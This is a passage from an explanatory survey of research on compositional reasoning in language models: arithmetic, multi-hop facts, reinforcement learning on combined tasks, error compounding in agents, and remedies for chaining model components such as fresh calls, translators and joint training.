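When a model multiplies two four-digit numbers, the last digit of the answer depends on one product of single digits, but the fourth digit from the right depends on ten. A model that writes only the answer must combine all ten before writing that digit.

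Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 four-digit multiplications. The model got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole answers. It learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one almost at once, then the third from the right, but never the four in between. Standard training changes a model in small steps that each reduce its error, and this model reached a point where no small step helped. A 12-layer model got stuck the same way. An earlier team had reached 95% with a much larger model of 2 billion parameters, so scale may help without making the model exact.

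The same two-layer design reached 100% on 1,000 test problems when trained with a different method, called implicit chain of thought. The training examples at first included the written working, and the researchers removed a few more tokens of it in each round until only the question and answer remained. The model learned to compute products of digit pairs in its first layer, store them at earlier positions in the text, and collect the ones it needed in its second layer. As a more direct remedy, the researchers then kept the standard examples but also trained the model to predict the running total, sₖ + rₖ₋₁, at each digit. That model reached 99%.

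Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication requires a model to connect distant digits only because the numbers are written in a line. When a program lays out the products of binary digits on a grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for one step from numbers of two to six binary digits. When a program applied the rule repeatedly, the network multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits without an error. Wei tested only 50 pairs of numbers at each of the longer lengths, so by the rule of three the failure rate there could be as high as 6%.

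Both accounts suggest having a person who already understands multiplication do part of the decomposition for the model. Bai and colleagues supplied the intermediate values, and Wei supplied a layout in which the model never needed distant ones.

### Longer sums than in training

Addition has been easier to extend to longer numbers, and the main obstacle was again how models track position. A standard transformer receives a signal for each token's position in the whole text. To add two long numbers, it must work out which digits belong in the same column, and some of those digits may sit at positions it never saw in training.

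In 2024, Sean McLeish and colleagues gave each digit a signal for its position within its number, so that digits in the same column had the same signal. During training, they started counting positions from a random number, so that even short sums trained the model on high positions. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their models added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. This result is an example of internal composition and strong evidence against a general limit on transformers. But the signal suits arithmetic and has no obvious use in tasks such as reading a contract.

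Nayoung Lee and colleagues (2025) kept the standard design but trained the model partly on its own answers. They started with addition of numbers up to ten digits long, had the model solve slightly longer problems, added its answers to the training data, and repeated the process. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers. The method works because a model that is nearly perfect at one length is usually still quite accurate at the next. Because the model trains on its own answers, errors can accumulate, and for harder tasks the researchers had to filter out suspicious answers. A firm could try the same approach on invoices with more and more lines, but only if it can catch wrong answers before training on them.

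### Combining facts and answers

Failures of composition also appear when each part is a factual question the model can answer correctly. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models combined questions, such as what the telephone calling code is for the country where a celebrity was born, and also asked the two parts separately. They measured the compositionality gap, which is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those whose two parts it answers correctly. The gap was about 40% and did not shrink as the models grew, even though larger models answered more of the separate questions correctly. It narrowed when the model wrote out the intermediate question and its answer first.

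Training experiments suggest a reason. In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts about how entities were related and some of the two-step conclusions that followed from them. The models soon memorised the training data, but they learned to draw new two-step conclusions correctly only much later in training, a delayed generalisation known as grokking. Even then, they could combine only facts that had appeared in other combinations during training.

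The researchers traced this to where the model stored its facts. It looked up the first fact in its early layers and the second in its later layers, but training on a fact in isolation stored it only in the early layers, where the second lookup couldn't reach it. This limit applies when the model answers directly. If it first writes down the intermediate answer, it can do the second lookup in its early layers too.

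Arian Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested composition with school arithmetic, where models write out their working. They joined pairs of problems from GSM8K so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. A model that solves 90% of the first problems and 90% of the second problems separately should solve about 81% of the pairs. Most models solved fewer pairs than their separate scores implied, and the gap was larger for small, cheap models and for those specialised in mathematics. The researchers attributed the gap to models being distracted by the extra text and making mistakes on the second problem. They found no sign that the models had memorised the original test.

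A program could achieve roughly the expected figure by sending the model the first problem, inserting its answer into the second, and sending that separately. The shortfall therefore measures what the model loses by combining the problems itself. Hosseini and colleagues also found that finetuning could widen the shortfall. With longer training on GSM8K problems, a model kept improving on single problems but got worse at pairs.

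### Reinforcement learning on combinations

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that training can teach composition. The researchers wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or adding a mirror image, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama 3.1-8B what each function does. The model produced worked examples with the definitions in view, but the researchers removed the definitions before finetuning, so it had to remember each function by name.

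They then divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on problems from one group, and tested it on combinations of functions from the other. They compared reinforcement learning with rejection finetuning, in which the model trains on the worked answers it got right.

| Second stage of training | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
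| Rejection finetuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%. If combining functions had added no further errors, the model would have got about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples right. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy on combinations of four functions from 1% to 15%, although the model had never practised on more than two.

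Before this training, more than half of the model's failures on triples came from ignoring the combination, for instance by analysing only one function. Afterwards, those failures disappeared, and the most common mistake was applying a single function incorrectly. Better components would therefore have helped the retrained model more than the original one.

The ability also carried over to a different task, in which the model had to combine numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning on a mix of single functions and pairs, all applied to strings, accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. With four numbers, it reached only about 6%. A model without earlier training on the number task did not benefit.

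Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a 2026 workshop paper, supports Yuan and colleagues with experiments on a small transformer that rewrites strings of symbols by fixed rules. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that it had rarely solved before, even with many more attempts, while the gains from rejection finetuning levelled off.

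In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five algebra problems only if its earlier supervised training had included chains of two. Without those two-problem chains, the model didn't improve, even though it could solve the individual problems.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, had models write short programs for changing coloured grids, using 119 basic operations. They counted a task as solved if any of 64 attempts worked. Supervised training on single operations, followed by reinforcement learning, solved none of the two-operation tasks. Adding 250 good two-operation examples to the supervised training raised the share solved to 33.6%. Reinforcement learning after supervised training added only about two points, and it did not help with programs of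 three or four operations.

The examples had to be irreducible, meaning that no single operation could produce the same result. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is reducible because it has the same effect as one 180-degree rotation, so a model can learn that shortcut instead of the combination. One 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.3% with irreducible examples and 0.6% with reducible ones. A developer who generates synthetic data for a multi-step component should therefore check whether fewer steps would give the same answers.

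Different starting points may explain much of the disagreement, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. Yuan and colleagues started with a model that could already solve many pairs given enough attempts, and they trained it on pairs. The reinforcement learning in *Select and Improve* began with chains of three, and Ma and Anand's model never solved a two-operation task after learning only single operations. In all these experiments, training on the parts alone did little to improve performance on the whole task.

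He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They used data structures, such as lists and search trees, which are standard ways for programs to organise information. They trained one version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on whole sequences of operations. They trained both on problems of size 5 to 10 and tested them on problems of up to size 30.

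Training on single operations improved those operations but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The difference was greatest on tasks that required the model to work on several branches and then merge the results. Every version of the model was almost perfect on the single operations, but the version trained only on single operations soon fell to near zero on the whole task as problems grew. The version trained on whole tasks did much better, though it also declined steeply. A small trial with requests to software tools showed the same pattern.

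### From invented worlds to real questions

These experiments use artificial tasks, so their gains might not carry over to ordinary language. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested whether they do. A program generated groups of 25 fictional people, a short article about each person's family, friends and interests, and questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" It could derive the correct answers by logic from the facts it had generated.

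The researchers trained models by reinforcement learning on 10,000 of these questions, with all the articles in the prompt. They then tested the models on five sets of questions about real or realistic facts, again supplying the relevant passages mixed with irrelevant ones. The F1 score of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, rose by between 56% and 131% of its starting value. The training questions were about invented people, so they could not have taught the model any facts about the real world.

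Training on other synthetic problems also helped. Kabra and colleagues used program-generated arithmetic word problems to compare reinforcement learning with supervised finetuning on complete solutions. The table gives accuracy on new problems from the same program and F1 scores on HotpotQA, whose questions each require two Wikipedia passages.

| Model and training | Synthetic arithmetic | HotpotQA |
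|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, before training | 2% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, supervised | 77% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reinforcement learning | 65% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before training | 14% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, supervised | 77% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning | 85% | 0.67 |

Supervised finetuning gave the smaller model the better score on the synthetic task but the worse score on real questions. The cheque tests showed a similar reversal.

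Part of such a gain can come from learning to format answers correctly. When the researchers rewarded one older model only for putting its answer in the required format, its HotpotQA score rose from 0.02 to 0.43. The Qwen3 models gained little or nothing from this format-only reward, so better formatting can't account for most of their improvement. Their reasoning also included more of the correct intermediate answers as training went on.

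Reinforcement learning on real questions still worked better than training on invented ones, and even the improved scores are far too low for a chain of components. These results show that synthetic data can teach a general skill of combining facts, but not that it can bring one component's error rate below one in 1,950.

### The Illusion of Thinking

By 2025, the leading models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested whether this written working had solved the problem of composition. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

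"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with standard versions from the same developers, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On easy puzzles, the standard models did as well or better while generating less text. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on hard ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models wrote less working. Giving them the solution procedure did not prevent the failure.

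The Apple team saw this as a basic limit on reasoning, but compounding errors would also produce a sharp fall. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 77% of eight-disc puzzles, which take 255 moves. With the same accuracy per move, it would solve 36% of ten-disc puzzles and under 2% of twelve-disc puzzles.

The most widely shared reply was *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Its human author, Alex Lawsen, credited Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, with most of the writing and later described the paper as a joke, but some of its objections were sound. The largest Hanoi solutions were too long for the models' output limits. The larger versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, yet the Apple team had marked the models as failing them. The reply also argued that the number of moves is a poor measure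 of difficulty, since a long Hanoi solution repeats one simple rule. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, they succeeded.

A later replication by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) supported one side on river crossings and the other on the Tower of Hanoi. When the researchers used only river crossings that had a solution, models handled more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight discs even when they gave the solution a few moves at a time, so output limits could not explain the whole failure.

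The dispute was partly about which kind of composition the tests should measure. Writing out a thousand moves tests whether a model can execute a procedure internally without a mistake, while writing a program tests whether it understands the procedure and leaves the execution to a computer. The program would be enough for the invoice firm. Models can also execute very long procedures if a system outside the model combines the steps. In late 2025, a system that used separate model calls for each move, with voting, completed a Tower of Hanoi of more than a million moves.

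Published scores for the leading 2026 models on the four Apple puzzles are hard to find, but models have clearly improved at arithmetic since 2023. Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right. GPT-6.1 Sol was almost always right in Mohsenvand's 2026 tests, which included far longer numbers. The early failures therefore did not reflect a permanent limit on language models. Small models of the size developers use as components have improved less. For example, He and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model collapsed on branching tasks.

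### When a program does the combining

Using an external program to combine the model's steps removes several of these failures, because the program always applies the second function, stores intermediate values and runs the steps in order. Lai and colleagues' finetuned model, for example, could add 100-digit numbers one step at a time but not in a single answer.

But each component still has to handle the inputs that earlier steps produce. Besides the 321-parameter network, Wei trained five other designs, including transformers, to carry out one step of the multiplication. All five reached 100% accuracy on single steps in training, but their accuracy fell to zero when a program applied the steps repeatedly to numbers longer than those in training. The program combined the steps correctly, but the larger grids were out of distribution for the networks.

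The same could happen if a program chained Yuan and colleagues' string functions. The model learned each function on strings of 3 to 10 letters. One function adds a string's mirror image, which turns 10 letters into 20, so the next call would give the model an input twice as long as any it had practised on. The 81% success rate for pairs depends on the model handling such strings as well as short ones.

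He and colleagues give a formula for this risk. They were studying a single model's internal steps, but the reasoning also applies to a component that a program calls repeatedly:

probability of failure ≤ C × e.

Here e is the component's error rate on the mix of inputs used in its single-step training, which a developer would normally also use for testing. For each kind of input, the relevant ratio is its share of the inputs at each step of a correct run, summed over all steps and divided by its share of the training mix. C is the largest of these ratios.

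Suppose a component reads one invoice line at a time, each run has five lines, and the component's error rate on the training mix is 0.1%. If the mix in use is the same, C is 5 and the chain fails at most 0.5% of the time. Now suppose that discounted lines make up 1% of the training mix but 20% of the lines in use. C becomes 5 × 20% ÷ 1% = 100, and the limit on the chain's failure rate rises to 10%. The chain would fail that often if all the component's errors were on discounted lines and no two fell in the same run.

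If discounted lines never appear in the training mix, like the credit notes in the earlier example, the formula gives no limit. Wei's successful network avoided this problem in two ways. It was trained on random intermediate states, and its input at each step was only a small neighbourhood of cells, so longer numbers required more steps but no unfamiliar inputs. A developer can copy the first method by running the chain on varied inputs, recording what each component receives, and adding those inputs, with correct labels, to that component's training data. The second method works only if the program can cut the task into fixed-size pieces, as Mohsenvand's did with its three-cell views.

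## What happens to errors when components are chained?

The compounding formula describes the average decline in success over long tasks fairly well, but it describes individual runs poorly. Some tasks fail nearly every time and others hardly ever, and one mistake can make the next more likely. A component can also fail on a correct input because the previous component wrote it in an unfamiliar form. Developers can reduce the last two problems by controlling what each component receives and training it on the inputs it will get in use.

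### The half-life of an agent

The best-known test of a constant error rate uses AI agents. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had agents attempt 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each would take a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On tasks twice that long, it would succeed 25% of the time.

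A constant failure rate also predicts that the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is 32% as long as the longest it completes half the time (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), or about three times shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that the 80% lengths were four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent METR tested, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Agents therefore failed on short tasks more often than their half-lives implied.

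In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate after Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data. Hamilton fitted the curve

S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^k],

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, s sets the time scale, and k sets the shape. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

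The curve's shape matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant failure rate implies 99% success on tasks of up to 52 seconds, while k = 0.6 implies it only up to about 3 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than Hamilton's. Ord concluded that nobody knows which curve is right at that level, so a developer can't use them to work out how long a task an agent can complete with the reliability a long chain needs.

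A falling curve also does not show that an agent makes fewer errors as it gets further into a task. Ord pointed out in a footnote that a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, as the mix of easy and hard invoices did earlier. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's are compatible with a constant or even rising failure rate within every task.

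The compounding formula fits better when tasks are more uniform. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs in which agents did generated tasks of increasing length. The formula's geometric decline fitted better than a straight line or a threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or a cliff. Strong models stayed near perfect up to a certain length and then failed, which a developer would not discover by testing only short chains.

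### Clustered failures

Repeated runs give more direct evidence against independence. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, who looked at sets of repeated runs, each set from one agent on one task. In 83% of the sets, every run succeeded or every run failed. If errors were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of them.

Errors also cluster within runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. Across four sets of tasks, 4% to 14% of steps in successful runs were incorrect, compared with 32% to 65% in failed runs. Some of this clustering comes from the labelling rule, which marks every step that depends on an earlier mistake as incorrect until the agent fixes the mistake. The labels therefore count errors in steps with incorrect inputs, which the per-step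 error rate, e, excludes.

Successful runs on customer-service tasks averaged 12.6 steps, of which 8% were incorrect, or about one mistake per run. Most of these runs would have counted as failures under the compounding formula, which assumes that every error is fatal.

It is hard to tell from such records whether mistakes cause more mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 2,518 runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from the first one. But it warns that hard tasks produce both early and late errors, so the early ones can appear to cause the later ones. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an example from Mehtiyev and Assunção, who studied 9,374 coding-agent runs and found that the usual link between longer runs and failure reversed once they controlled for task difficulty.

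### Execution with the plan supplied

An experiment can separate these explanations by controlling which mistakes appear in a model's context. Sinha and colleagues used this method to test whether the error rate is constant, as their horizon formula assumes. They gave models a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no knowledge beyond the list and didn't have to plan beyond the next word, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

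All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Errors carried over from earlier totals don't explain this, because the researchers marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Over equally long runs, the models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell when they had to keep a running total, and fell much faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

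To find out why accuracy fell over successive turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the past answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so some of the decline came from the length of the text. Accuracy fell further when more of the past answers were wrong, an effect the researchers called self-conditioning. They suggested that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

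Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors in the history rose.

Earlier mistakes did not reduce the accuracy of Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. At turn 100, these models were as accurate after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. The researchers suggested that the training may have taught the models to aim for the right answer instead of the likeliest continuation, or that the models may have treated each turn separately because the software deleted their earlier reasoning. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not stop earlier mistakes from reducing their accuracy.

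Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single answer. Without it, none of the models could add more than six numbers at a time with 80% accuracy. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

Another remedy, telling models to recheck their previous total on every turn, helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks filled up the context window and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked much better, and keeping fewer turns made the runs last longer. Deleting earlier turns is only possible when the remaining ones contain everything the next step needs.

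External composition can delete the record of a model's past mistakes by default. If a program starts a new model call for each step and supplies only the current state, the model has no such record to continue. The finetuned arithmetic executor, which made about one error in 25,000 calls, worked this way. Sinha and colleagues got all their results from general models and noted that finetuning for the task might change them.

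Self-conditioning probably occurs outside this artificial task. The researchers read annotated failures of agents on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% looked similar, with the agent repeating or building on its own mistakes. These estimates are rough because it is often a matter of opinion which step in such tasks was wrong.

### The same steps inside a longer task

Reasoning doesn't remove every effect of length. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, a starting number and two lists of numbers, a and b. The model had to compute xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ for each position k and report every result. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem. The model attempted 100 problems of each length, eight times each.

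The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version of the task, but in only 573 of 800 at the long version, which differed only in having more steps afterward. Three more comparisons on this model, using new problems or settings, found gaps of 9.5 to 14 percentage points. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 31.5 points lower on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps instead of 48.

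Most of the damage seems to have come from the longer lists. In one comparison, where the full gap was 12.8 points, the model recovered only 3.7 points when Zhao supplied the long lists but asked for only the first 24 results. Passing a component one invoice line at a time, instead of the whole invoice with an instruction to read line 7, should avoid much of this loss.

The error rate also rose within each long run. If it had been constant for each problem, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. The actual success rate was about 50 percentage points lower than that. Zhao made this comparison problem by problem, so a mix of easy and hard problems can't explain the gap. The compounding formula can therefore greatly overestimate the success rate of a single model doing many steps in one answer.

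### MD5 in 196 calls

Sinha's and Zhao's tasks involve small numbers and simple steps. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a longer procedure: computing MD5, a standard method for turning a piece of text into a 128-bit fingerprint. MD5 scrambles its input so thoroughly that a single wrong bit along the way almost always makes the result wrong.

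The procedure keeps four 32-bit numbers and updates them over 64 rounds. In each round, the model called three tools, which did the arithmetic exactly. The model copied the current numbers into each call, then moved the four numbers into their new positions for the next round. Including two calls to set up and two to finish, the procedure took 196 calls, and the model had to carry the numbers correctly from each call to the next.

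Through one hosting company, the model finished 34 runs and got 21 of them right. If errors were independent, this 62% success rate would imply an error rate of about 0.25% per call. Another 71 runs produced no fingerprint. The researchers left all 71 out of the success rate because some were development runs that they had stopped. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate to 20% and raise the implied error rate to 0.8% per call. Through a second hosting company, the same model finished only two of 73 runs and got both wrong.

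The researchers knew the correct value at every step, so they could find the first mistake in each failed run. It never came from the tools. Most often, the model put the four numbers in the wrong positions. Other runs failed because it skipped a call, repeated one or stopped early. In seven long runs, it jumped from round 39 to round 48. Independent errors at a constant rate would almost never produce the same gap seven times. The skipped rounds are the second half of a block of 16, so the model may have treated the block as finished halfway through.

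Success depended heavily on whether the software returned the model's earlier reasoning to it at each turn. Without that reasoning, runs usually broke down within the first 12 to 24 calls, and putting the same words into the model's ordinary messages didn't help. Deleting history improved accuracy in the summing task, where the latest total is enough to continue, but the MD5 task also required the model to keep track of which round it was in and which number belonged where.

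Pai and Xian see their result as evidence that a model can run a long, exact procedure without a program to control it. The errors they found also support the opposite design, in which a program stores the four numbers, moves them and counts the rounds. This would take only a few lines of code and would remove the most common kinds of failure. In the invoice chain, the program should likewise keep the invoice number and total in variables, so no component has to copy them.

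### Mismatched inputs

Even with fresh calls and stored values, errors can arise when one component passes its output to the next. The output can pass its own test and still be unlike anything in the next component's training data.

Suppose the matching component has an error rate of 0.1% when supplier names are spelled as in the firm's records, and 5% when they aren't. If the extraction component passes on 10% of names in another form, such as "Mueller" for "Müller", the matching component's error rate in use is 0.59%. This is nearly six times its test result, and testing each component separately would not reveal the increase.

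In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed an extreme form of this problem in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's decisions. Their learner makes a mistake with probability e at each step while it is in situations the expert would have reached. A mistake may put it in a situation the expert never encountered, such as a car halfway off the road. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong.

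Over n steps, a mistake at the first step can spoil n outputs, one at the second step can spoil n − 1, and so on. Adding these up gives an expected number of wrong outputs of up to

e × [n + (n − 1) + … + 1] = e × n(n + 1)/2.

If a mistake at one step can make every later output wrong, the average number of wrong outputs can grow with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples it. With a 0.05% error rate over 100 steps, up to 2.5 outputs per run are wrong on average, compared with 0.05 if each mistake affected only its own step.

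This result describes the number of wrong outputs rather than the chance of a run with no errors. If a single error makes the whole chain fail, later errors don't lower the system's success rate any further. They matter when a later component could have repaired the first mistake. A component trained only on correct inputs is unlikely to detect a faulty one, which keeps the chance of recovery low.

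In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the researchers add these examples to the training data and retrain. After enough rounds, the error grows only in proportion to the number of steps, provided the expert could recover easily from a single mistake. In a racing game, a driver trained with DAgger learned to stay on the track. A driver trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off, however many laps it trained on, because those laps didn't show how to recover.

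The equivalent for a chain is the method already described, in which the developer records the inputs each component receives and adds them, with correct labels, to that component's training data. The developer has to repeat this because retraining a component changes what the next one receives.

Whoever labels the recorded inputs must decide what the component should output when an input is wrong. If the extraction component passes on €48 for an order worth €48,000, the matching component should output a warning rather than a match. It can learn to do this only if its input also includes the price on the order. Distillation on a student's own outputs is similar, because it trains the model to continue answers that may already contain its own mistakes.

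### A translator between components

A developer can also change the inputs to suit the component. *One Request, Multiple Experts* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the engineers who run local electricity networks. An engineer might ask how a new solar plant would affect the network's voltage. A general language model, the planner, divides the request into subtasks and describes each in plain language. Specialised tools then fetch data, run simulations and find the best settings for equipment.

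One tool is a finetuned component that edits a computer model of the network, for example by adding a solar plant. The researchers trained it from Qwen3-8B on 1,680 synthetic pairs of requests and edited networks. One language model generated the pairs, then a second model and a set of fixed rules checked them. Each tool has a translator, another general model, that rewrites the planner's description in the form that tool needs. For the finetuned component, this is the form of its training examples.

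When the component received the planner's descriptions directly, only 88% of its outputs were correct. All of them were in a valid format, so a format check would have caught none of the errors. Adding the translator raised the share of correct outputs to 98%, which removed about five-sixths of the errors without any change to the component.

The researchers tested the whole system on 40 requests, running each three times.

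| System | With Qwen-Plus as the general model | With DeepSeek-V3 as the general model |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Finetuned component without its translator | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| General model in place of the finetuned component | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| One general model calling all the tools | 65.0% | 66.7% |

With Qwen-Plus, the system was less accurate using the finetuned component without a translator than using an ordinary general model for the same job. Finetuning had made the component good at one form of request, but the planner sent another. With DeepSeek-V3, finetuning helped even without the translator. The test was small. An accuracy of 95.8% means five failures in 120 runs, and repeated runs of the same request aren't independent. But removing the translator caused the same drop, to 83.3%, with both general models.

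A translator can itself fail, like the formatting calls in the arithmetic system, so it is worth adding only if it prevents more errors than it introduces. In the electricity system, the translator also added a few seconds to each request.

### Tracking a false fact

Rewriting an input into a standard form doesn't help if the content is wrong. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) followed a wrong statement through a chain to see how long the damage lasted. Each of their models first summarised a simulated company's history as a written state, then predicted how a series of up to ten management actions would change that state.

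The experiment compared two ways of making the prediction. In the chained version, the model predicted the state after one action, and that prediction became the input for the next call. In the single-call version, the model received all the actions at once and listed the changes each would cause. Ordinary code then applied these changes to the original state, so the model never received its own predictions as input.

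One experiment added a false statement to the first state, that the company was losing an extra $5,000 a week. On a 100-point measure of how well the models predicted cash, customers and open issues, the chained version lost an average of 11.1 points. The loss was 8.0 points after one action and 12.0 after ten, and it never exceeded 13.6. The error persisted but didn't grow out of control the way errors can in the worst case from imitation learning. A false statement about something irrelevant to the score had almost no effect.

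The single-call version lost 5.4 points after its first stage of training and 1.7 after the last. Comparing the 1.7 with the chained version's result isn't entirely fair, because the last stage included rewards that the chained version didn't receive. With the same training, the single-call version scored 3.1 points higher than the chained version on ordinary predictions without a false fact.

The method's practice of listing only changes is also useful in a chain. A component that rewrites a whole record can corrupt any field, including those that shouldn't change. If it lists only its changes, code can copy the other fields. On 500 science-game examples, listing changes instead of rewriting the whole state raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 0.499 to 0.556, and GPT-5.2's from 0.597 to 0.625. The matching component should therefore return an order number for the program to add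 to the invoice record, not a new copy of the record.

### Training components together

All these remedies handle each component separately and rely on knowing its correct outputs. A developer may have only the original inputs and the correct final results, such as a year of invoices and the ledger entries that clerks made from them. To train the components on this data, the developer must work out how much each one contributed to a right or wrong result, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

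Lin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades*, treat the whole chain as one probability model. The probability of a complete run is the product of the probabilities that the components gave to their own outputs, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each component. Once all the intermediate outputs are known, each component can train on its own term. The difficulty is finding good intermediate outputs, which the method does as follows:

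1. Run the chain on a training question.
2. If it reaches the correct answer, keep every intermediate output from the run.
3. If it doesn't, run a version of the chain that receives the correct answer with the question, and keep intermediate outputs that lead to that answer.
4. Train each component's adapter on its own inputs and outputs from the runs that were kept.
5. Repeat with the improved components.

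Each intermediate output also has a type, such as a list of reasoning steps or an arithmetic expression, and the program rejects any output that doesn't fit. In one chain, one component writes out reasoning about a word problem, another turns the reasoning into an expression, and ordinary code calculates the result. The components quickly learned to produce outputs of the right type. On one set of arithmetic problems, the share of outputs that the program couldn't parse fell from 83% after the first round of training to 1% after the second.

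The researchers compared this with prompt optimisation, which leaves the model's weights fixed. A program tries different instructions and examples for each component and keeps those that give the best final results.

| Task and model | Optimised prompts | Components trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on financial reports, Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 24.7% |
| Questions on financial reports, Gemma 2 27B | 12.7% | 34.0% |
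| Word problems answered with an expression, Gemma 2 27B | 57.1% | 75.9% |
| Word problems in several languages, Gemma 7B | 1.6% | 27.3% |
| Word problems in several languages, Gemma 2 27B | 81.9% | 82.2% |

The gains were largest for weaker models and for tasks with strict formats, and one strong model gained almost nothing. Even the best scores are far too low for a dependable chain. Lin and colleagues didn't compare their method with training each component separately on correct intermediate outputs, so these results don't show that joint training is better when such outputs are available.

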